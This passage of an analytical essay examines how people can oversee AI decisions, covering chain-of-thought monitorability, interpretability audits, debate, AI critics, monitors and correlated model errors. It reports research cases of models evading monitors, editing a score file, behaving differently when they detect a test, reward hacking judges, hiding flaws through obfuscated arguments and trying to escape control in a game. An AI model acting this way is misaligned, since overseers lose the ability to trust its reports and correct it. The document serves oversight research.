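The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She pointed out that an explanation is sometimes wrong unless it matches the opaque model perfectly, in which case the organisation could use the explanation as its model. With a readable model, people can inspect the actual rule that makes the decision.

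Rudin thinks simple models often make no more mistakes than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models matched complex ones. In their own housing data, a model that used two facts was almost as accurate as one that used eight.

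An agency can test both kinds of model on the same cases to find out how much accuracy a readable one would lose in a new setting, which these comparisons don't establish. Suppose the benefits agency's opaque model gets 1% of claims wrong and the best readable model gets 1.2% wrong. Choosing the readable one would mean 2,000 more errors a year. But if someone reading the rules noticed a faulty one that caused 3,000 wrongful refusals, correcting it would more than offset the extra errors.

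The apartment experiments count against the idea that each reviewer will catch more errors if she can see the rule. A better argument for readable models is that a few people can examine the whole rule before it decides any cases, with time to discuss it and consult lawyers or claimants. Robodebt's rule was simple enough that a legislator with no technical training could have asked why income from one month counted towards another. The scheme still ran for years, so somebody must also be willing to act on what they read.

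Readable models are harder to build for scans and ordinary language, where a single pixel, for example, means little alone. An agency that refused to use opaque models for these tasks might have to give up some accuracy or leave the work to people.

### What a language model writes while it reasons

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. For a benefit claim, the text might list the documents, calculate the claimant's income and compare it with the limit. People can follow the text without expertise, so it seems to be the explanation a non-expert needs. A caseworker can check it for invented documents and arithmetic errors.

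The text is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because it might mention only the claimant's income when her surname also influenced the decision. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch what AI systems do.

OpenAI has since reported that this source of evidence became less reliable in one of its models. The reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

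These results come largely from tests that pushed the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid its reasoning in text about something else, and in its overall tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A model can therefore behave better while giving people less evidence of why. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

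Later designs could make the text even less informative. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal state through the same layers several times so it can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping that reasoning open to monitoring.

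A government agency that relies on reasoning text would therefore need to test it again whenever the developer replaced the model. Its staff might not notice a change, since the new text could read just as fluently as the old.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside a model for reasons that its written explanation may omit. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens for translating part of that state into words.

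To build the lens, researchers calculate how much a slight change to the numbers at one layer would raise the model's chance of producing each word, either next or later on. They average these effects over a thousand texts, so the result reflects what a pattern of numbers generally leads the model to say, not just its role in one sentence. When applied to a new text, the lens gives a ranked list of words at each point.

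Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether these patterns affected the model's answers. In one test, they asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the model's processing between the two. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Feature attribution could have shown that "webs" mattered, but not that the model had used the idea of a spider to reach its answer.

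The lens can also reveal problems that don't appear in a model's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit in which a Claude model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that recorded it. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readings as the model typed the false figures. In another test, a model faced a staged opportunity to blackmail an executive and didn't take it, but the readings included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Someone who saw only the original result would have been too confident about how the model would behave outside a test.

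A non-expert can read a list of words but may not know what it means. If "fraud" appeared while the agency's system read a claim, the word could reflect the model's assessment of the claimant, or a letter in the file about someone else's fraud. The researchers could test their interpretation by changing the pattern and running the model again. To do the same, the agency would need specialists and access to the model's internal state, which the seller of a closed model may not provide. Outsiders can at least examine the method on open models, and the blog post *J-Space* repeats a small example on one.

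Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A list with no worrying words is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The lens also misses much of what a model does. According to Anthropic, the patterns it picks up make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed those patterns, Claude could barely solve problems that took several steps, but it still answered multiple-choice questions and sorted texts by mood about as well as before. If a model uses the same kind of process to refuse a benefit claim as it does to sort texts, its reasons may not show up in the lens's readings.

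## AI assistance for human judges

Someone who can't check an answer or tell how a system reached it may still be able to judge it with another AI system's help. Researchers call this scalable oversight, though *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, uses the term "amplified oversight". It aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not do or judge unaided. If it works, premise 4 holds for decisions that are too difficult for the available reviewers, as well as for those that are too numerous.

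The helper may be as capable as the system it assesses, or even a copy of it. The judge therefore needs a procedure that works even when the helper is wrong or dishonest.

Such procedures are hard to test because nobody can check the judge's answer when the right one is unknown. Researchers get around this with a design called sandwiching. They choose questions that experts can answer, give them to non-experts with AI help, and measure how close the non-experts come to the experts' score. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces the design to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra.

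*Confirmation bias* recommends comparing every oversight method with deferring to the AI. Suppose people with no medical training diagnose 60% of scans correctly and radiologists diagnose 90%. If AI help raises the untrained group to 80%, it closes two-thirds of the gap. But if the AI alone scores 85%, the group would have done better by copying it.

### Splitting a question into parts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that are each small enough to solve. For example, an official deciding whether a 2,000-page plan for a dam meets the safety rules could have AI assistants find the passages on flooding, compare each one with the rules and report back, so that she would only have to read a few pages.

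A related proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, automates this process. Developers train an AI to imitate a person working with assistants. They then give the person copies of the new AI as assistants, so that the group can handle harder questions, and repeat both steps.

The official can judge every part of a question correctly and still reach the wrong overall conclusion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI to do safety research, warns that correct pieces of research could still add up to an overconfident conclusion. The blog post of the same name gives a reason: neither splitting a question nor debating it provides a good way to combine correlated evidence.

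Suppose five analyses all find that a dam is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same faulty survey of the riverbed, that chance could be as high as 1 in 5. An official who checked the analyses one at a time might never notice that they shared a survey.

### AI critics

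Human judges can also ask an AI system to find flaws in an answer. A programmer may not spot a mistake in a long program, but if the AI system reports that the program crashes when a list is empty, she can check by running it with an empty list.

Elasky and colleagues cite studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code that AI had written. The AI critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

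An AI critic that invents problems could create more errors than it fixes at the benefits agency. Suppose it examines the 220,000 decisions that the agency's reviewers check. It finds the problem in 80% of the 2,200 wrong decisions and invents one in 3% of the 217,800 correct decisions. Reviewers who act on every criticism will fix 1,760 errors and create 6,534. If they investigate each criticism, and accept 90% of the real problems but only 10% of the invented ones, they will fix 1,584 errors and create about 650. The critic is therefore useful only if reviewers can investigate the problems it reports.

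Elasky and colleagues found something similar when the judge was an AI. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In one condition, only the stronger model defended its answer, and in the other, a critic also commented. The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

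In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often once a critic was involved, and treated its opinion as testimony instead of a claim to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But before giving human reviewers a critic, it is still worth asking whether it is better than they are at spotting errors and whether they will check what it reports.

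People can also become too trusting when they do check an AI system's answers. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which people evaluated answers from a system they knew was usually but not always right. The simple oversight methods tested had no overall advantage. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

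### Debate, with a ledger as an example

A critic can be wrong, so the system it criticises should have a chance to reply, and the critic may then have an answer to that reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this exchange into a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which one gave her the most true and useful information.

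The game is mainly meant for training AI systems. Developers would reward the systems for winning, and if honesty is the best strategy, the systems should learn to answer honestly. They could then answer questions without a debate each time. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say researchers must test in each setting.

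Debate can save a judge work. Suppose she wants to know the total of 1,024 payments in a ledger but has time to check only one receipt. One AI system, the defender, claims that the payments total $700,000. Another, the challenger, says this is wrong.

The defender must now give separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512, say $340,000 and $360,000. The judge checks that they add up to $700,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller totals must be wrong too, and the challenger picks one to dispute. The defender splits that half into two groups of 256, and they continue in the same way. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only one payment is left:

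1,024 / 2¹⁰ = 1

By now the defender has committed to an amount for this payment, say $900. The judge looks at the receipt, and if it shows $400, the defender loses.

A defender with the correct total can give correct figures in every round, so the receipt will match whichever payment the challenger disputes. But a defender with a wrong total must give at least one wrong figure in every round, and a competent challenger can follow these to a wrong payment. The judge does ten additions and checks one receipt instead of 1,024. A ledger of about a million payments would take only ten more rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle a dispute about the number of primes below some limit.

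The method depends on the receipt being genuine, because the judge would learn nothing from one the defender could forge. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the result.

### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues also compare debate with the kinds of problem that computer scientists study. Suppose the judge can do only a limited amount of checking. If an AI system gives her an answer with supporting evidence, she can settle questions for which some piece of evidence would convince her. The factors of a large number are an example. With H standing for the judge's check, q for the question and x for the evidence, the answer is yes if

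∃x H(q, x)

which means "there is some x that passes the check". Computer scientists call this class of problems NP.

In a debate, the opponent can reply. The answer is now yes if the first debater can say something that holds up whatever the opponent says next, given the best response to that, and so on:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here ∀ means "for every". Irving and colleagues show that, if both sides play perfectly and have enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

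The board game Go shows why replies help. A beginner can't tell whether an expert's move is the best. But if two perfect players continue the game from there, she can count the score at the end and see who won without understanding any of the moves.

Irving and colleagues call these comparisons "analogies only". Real AI systems don't play perfectly, and a human judge isn't an algorithm that is always right. In their first experiment, two AI systems debated which digit an image showed. They made their case by revealing single pixels to a judge, which was also a program. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's colour, so the judge always had reliable evidence, which a judge of spoken arguments often lacks.

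### Flaws that neither side can find

The challenger can win the dispute about the ledger because it can add up the payments itself. If it could not, it would have to guess which half to dispute in each round, and it would reach a single wrong payment, on average, in only one of 1,024 debates. A dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, report that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate.

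They explain it with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Its opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false, but would have to factorise the number to find out which. It guesses a range, probably the wrong one, and the debater divides that range into ten smaller ones. The judge eventually checks a single candidate, finds that it isn't a factor, and sides with the dishonest debater.

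Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing each side's task. The prover still divides its argument into smaller claims, but its opponent, now called the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim and show that the estimate for it is too high or too low.

In the example, the estimator gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it will probably choose a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it repeats the trick with that range, the next estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw.

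Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average in this game, without needing vastly more computing power. The disadvantage is that an honest prover can lose if its argument is correct but delicate. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, that majority survives even if one study in six turns out to be flawed. A proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole proof is right is only

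0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The method may reject a delicate argument even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since a judge can't distinguish it from a false argument made the same way. But this restriction could rule out many of the questions people most need help with.

The computing power required is another limitation. The upper bound on the estimator's work includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims the prover makes in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reducing the computing power needed as an open problem. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper also contained an error, which three of its authors found and fixed.

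### Judges who make predictable mistakes

These proofs assume that the judge gets the last, simplest question right. A dishonest debater can plan around a mistake she always makes, but not around occasional random ones.

Suppose ten of the 1,024 receipts in the ledger are from Germany, where "1.000" means one thousand, but the judge reads it as one. A judge who checked a random receipt would get a German one about 1% of the time. But in a debate, a dishonest challenger could reach a German receipt every time by disputing a half that contained one in each round. The honest defender would say that the payment was 1,000 euros, and would lose because the judge would read the receipt as one euro.

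Researchers call this judge hacking. A 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, discussed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), shows that judges' systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and suggests using diverse juries. If three judges each misread a receipt 10% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. A majority vote doesn't help if all three misread German numbers in the same way.

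People have many weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda mentions limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, among others. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how such limits affect the judgments used to train AI. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses changes to debate that might help, but only partly.

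### People as judges of debates

Early experiments on debate gave conflicting results. Many used reading comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer these questions, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debates did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports how Michael and colleagues explained the difference. Their debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, and the judge could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't read the story at all, whereas judges in the earlier experiments could look at it briefly.

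Hiding the story from the judge makes debate look more powerful, because the debaters can quote evidence that the judge would otherwise never see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI systems helped both human and AI judges when the story was hidden. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate to consulting a single AI adviser and to having the judge answer unaided. Carro and colleagues report that debate didn't consistently beat answering unaided when the judge had the same information as the debaters. That test is more relevant to judges who lack expertise, because they may have all the evidence and still not know what it means.

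In their own experiment, from October 2026, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. The topics were unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and the experiment hid no source text. Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

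With two statements to choose from, a person who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

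Debate clearly improved people's answers, but they had started out less accurate than random guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The margin of error for a group that small is about 10 percentage points, so their final score isn't clearly better than guessing. It was about 9 points higher than the final score with a single adviser, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

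Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, because people scored about as well on those as on the question they had seen debated. But their score on the related questions, 58.4%, wasn't significantly better than chance, so the experiment doesn't show that they learned anything they could apply elsewhere.

The votes are more encouraging, although Carro and colleagues produced them by combining answers people had already given, not by running separate experiments. Group discussion after the debate brought no further improvement. Confident answers were more often correct. After a debate, 75% of answers from people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% of answers overall. An agency could choose to act only on confident judgments, but these made up just 28% of the total.

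These questions were hard because the facts were obscure, but people didn't have to follow long chains of reasoning. Judging an unfamiliar proof or diagnosis could be much harder. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

Weaker AI systems benefited less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models showed no clear change unless the researchers first told them to hold particular beliefs. Many of the AI judges probably knew the facts already, so debate could add little. An agency that replaced its human judges with AI couldn't assume that debate would work as well.

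### When AI argues better than people

A natural objection to debate is that the judge may choose the more persuasive side instead of the truthful one. AI systems are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the views of 6,923 participants in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues and each spent about eight hours preparing.

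The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on average on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

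The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These results are most worrying for anyone who relies on a single AI adviser. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. In a debate, the judge also hears from an equally persuasive opponent, and a word limit can stop either side from overwhelming her with claims. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test debate, since each conversation had only one persuader. They also measured political attitudes, which can't be scored as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether AI is more persuasive when it is right.

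Even when both debaters are equally skilled, the truth may not have an advantage. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Worryingly, when the judges were copies of one model, those in a minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This supports using diverse juries, at least when the jurors are AI systems.

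### Debate as a way to train AI

Debate could also help when no person is available to judge each answer. Developers often train an AI system by having another AI system score its answers. The system being trained may learn to give wrong answers that earn high scores, which researchers call reward hacking. The risk is higher if the judge is the weaker system.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the same model wrote a solution and then criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, for example, the solver role received 0.75 of the reward and the critic role 0.25.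 The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to mislead the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. This is useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore made up

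(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, the model learned to fool it sooner, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this.

The critic needed a strict word limit. In early runs without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer texts. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but also kept the critic from making more detailed points that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers take such precautions. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the model Wells and colleagues used had already nearly mastered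 the problems.

### How large a gap AI assistance has bridged

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, closing about 16 points of the 59-point gap between them and a perfect expert, who would have scored 100%. Weighted voting closed about 19 points of a 54-point gap. Even in the best result, people answered more than a third of the two-choice questions incorrectly.

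The gap was smaller in the mathematics experiment. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, and the researchers used it to help train a model that could solve 74.7%. The gap was wider in one of Elasky and colleagues' tests on logic puzzles, where the judge solved 12.5% by itself and the model it judged solved 62.5%. A critic made the judge clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the judge can test a proposed rule against the worked examples that come with each puzzle, so checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

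Oversight seems to get harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested several kinds of oversight in four games. For a given difference in ability, debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer could argue that a system trained with debate is safe, but it covers only systems that aren't extremely superhuman, doing work in which a few mistakes are acceptable.

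For difficult decisions, the evidence only partly supports premise 4. AI assistance has helped people and weaker AI systems judge questions somewhat beyond their own ability, mostly when the dispute depended on a fact or step they could assess. No experiment here shows a non-expert reliably judging research mathematics or scans that radiologists disagree about. When a question is beyond every expert, sandwiching can't show whether the assistance worked, because there is no expert score to compare with.

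## Automatic monitors and limits, and who checks them

Many automated decisions are simple enough for people to judge but too fast or too numerous for them to check. A limit stops a system when it crosses a boundary people set in advance. A monitor automatically watches another system's decisions and flags or blocks some of them. Both can work at machine speed, but premise 5 also requires that people who can't keep up with the original system can tell whether the monitor or limit works.

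### Limits in securities trading

American stock exchanges share a circuit breaker that halts trading without anyone having to judge whether a fall in prices is serious. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7% below the previous day's close, every exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

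Brokers also use pre-trade risk controls, which check each order before it reaches an exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required them since 2011. If a broker limits a client's trading program to $10 million of open orders and the program already has $9.8 million outstanding, the control blocks a new order for $300,000 because it would bring the total to $10.1 million. A person would need a few seconds to do the same sum, and by then the program could have sent thousands more orders.

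The control needs no information about why the program tried to buy. Even if nobody at the broker understands the mathematics behind the strategy, the broker knows how much money it can afford to lose. Its staff can also test the control without expertise in trading strategies, by sending an order that is too large and seeing whether it goes through.

The American broker Knight Capital lacked adequate controls of this kind on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the software's outgoing orders with customers' orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

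Even a short pause in trading can help. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in an important stock-index contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover. No trader could have worked out the cause in five seconds, and regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger that day because it then required a 10% fall.

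People who set a trading limit don't need to understand the strategies it stops, but they do need to understand how traders will react to it. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that investors had a reason to sell quickly before the second one closed the market. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

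*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in companies, gives a more general reason to use limits. Agents can behave in far more ways than a person can track, so an organisation has to help its people follow more of that behaviour or restrict what its agents can do. The invented benefits agency could cap the number of payments its system may stop in a day at twice the usual figure. That would limit the harm from a faulty update that refused everyone, but it wouldn't catch 10,000 errors scattered over a year.

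### Monitors that send cases to people

To find scattered errors, the agency needs a tool that checks each decision. A commentary published on Mondaq compares monitors to factory safety systems, which turn activity nobody could follow into warnings people can act on. It argues that only another machine can now follow the most advanced AI agents, so people need such warnings to stay in charge.

Suppose the agency's monitor flags 95% of wrong decisions and, by mistake, 2% of correct ones. In a year it flags

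0.95 × 10,000 + 0.02 × 990,000 = 9,500 + 19,800 = 29,300

decisions. About 32% of them are wrong, compared with 1% of all decisions. The 50 reviewers used to check 220,000 cases a year at 24 minutes each, so they can now spend three hours on each flagged case, enough time to phone the claimant and ask for documents.

Reviewers do much more good even if the extra time doesn't make them more accurate. If they still catch 60% of the errors they see and wrongly override 5% of the correct decisions, they fix 5,700 errors and create 990. But if the errors are too hard for them and they catch only 10%, they fix only 950 and still create 990.

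| | Random review | Monitor, errors they can judge | Monitor, errors too hard for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 220,000 | 29,300 | 29,300 |
| Errors among them | 2,200 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Errors fixed | 1,320 | 5,700 | 950 |
| New errors created | 10,890 | 990 | 990 |
| Wrong decisions left | 19,570 | 5,290 | 10,040 |

The agency would have had 10,000 wrong decisions without reviewers, so the monitor and reviewers together gain nothing when the errors are too hard for the reviewers to recognize. The monitor makes the number of cases manageable, but it doesn't make them easier to judge.

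If the agency dropped the reviewers and let the monitor reverse every decision it flags, it would fix 9,500 errors and create 19,800 new ones. A monitor can be accurate enough to choose which cases people should review even if it is too inaccurate to decide them.

The agency can also make the monitor less sensitive. If it flagged 80% of wrong decisions and 0.5% of correct ones, reviewers would get 12,950 cases, 62% of them wrong. They would fix 4,800 errors and create about 250, for a net gain of 4,550 instead of 4,710. An agency with few reviewers might accept that because its reviewers would have less than half as many cases to check.

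Flags become less useful as errors become rarer. If the system made only 100 errors a year, the original monitor would flag about 20,100 decisions, of which only 95 would be wrong. Reviewers with the same habits would fix 57 errors and create 1,000. People watching for rare disasters therefore need a monitor with very few false alarms, or they will learn to dismiss what it flags. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a flagged decision is wrong, much as some AI judges believed a critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

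### Who checks the monitor

These calculations assume that the agency knows how good its monitor is. If its staff can't tell, they might buy a second monitor to check the first, but then they would need a reason to trust the second. *The CASE Framework* says that "an ungoverned governor fails silently". A broken monitor that flags nothing looks just like a good monitor watching a system that makes no errors, so the problem is easy to overlook.

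A second monitor could still be worth having, depending on whether it misses the same errors. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of the system's 10,000 errors, or 500. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

which is 25 errors. If four fifths of the misses are shared, both miss

0.8 × 0.05 = 4%

which is 400. The second monitor finds 475 of the errors that the first missed in one case and only 100 in the other. It also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions, independently, the agency has to deal with about 39,200 false alarms instead of 19,800.

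### Errors that AI models share

Evidence on how often AI models make the same mistakes comes mostly from tests in which they answer questions or judge text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer. In one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had announced any link between the two models, so outsiders could not have predicted this. More accurate models also had more errors in common, which makes it harder for an agency to find two good monitors that don't make the same mistakes.

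*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, that would probably not have happened even once.

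Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between two models' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar models could never raise the effective number of independent models above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

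People often disagree about these sentence pairs too, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share. But Kohli got almost the same result, 2.0 independent votes, when the models had to choose the better of two answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 models were worth only about two votes on right-or-wrong questions.

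Measured correlations are bad news for anyone who counts on independence, though they are lower than in the example where monitors share four fifths of their misses. If the agency's two monitors were as correlated as an average pair of Kohli's models, both would miss

0.05² + 0.391 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1%

of errors, or about 210. The second monitor would find more than half of what the first missed. That is only a rough guide, since Kohli's models were wrong far more often than 5% of the time and weren't monitoring anything.

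An organisation that uses several models could also send every disagreement between them to a lawyer instead of letting the majority win. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A lawyer who reviewed only the disagreements might still get a great many questions, and would never see those on which all the models gave the same wrong answer.

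### Chains of overseers

Another proposal is to build a chain in which people check a weak AI system they can understand, that system oversees a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to a system that nobody could oversee directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this would work.

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. In Mafia, a group has to identify the one member secretly working against it. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for sabotage hidden in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping a company's control. The fourth game was a debate, with the judge as overseer. The researchers then measured how skill at each game rose with a model's general ability, using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which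 a player rated 400 points above an opponent has about ten-to-one odds of winning.

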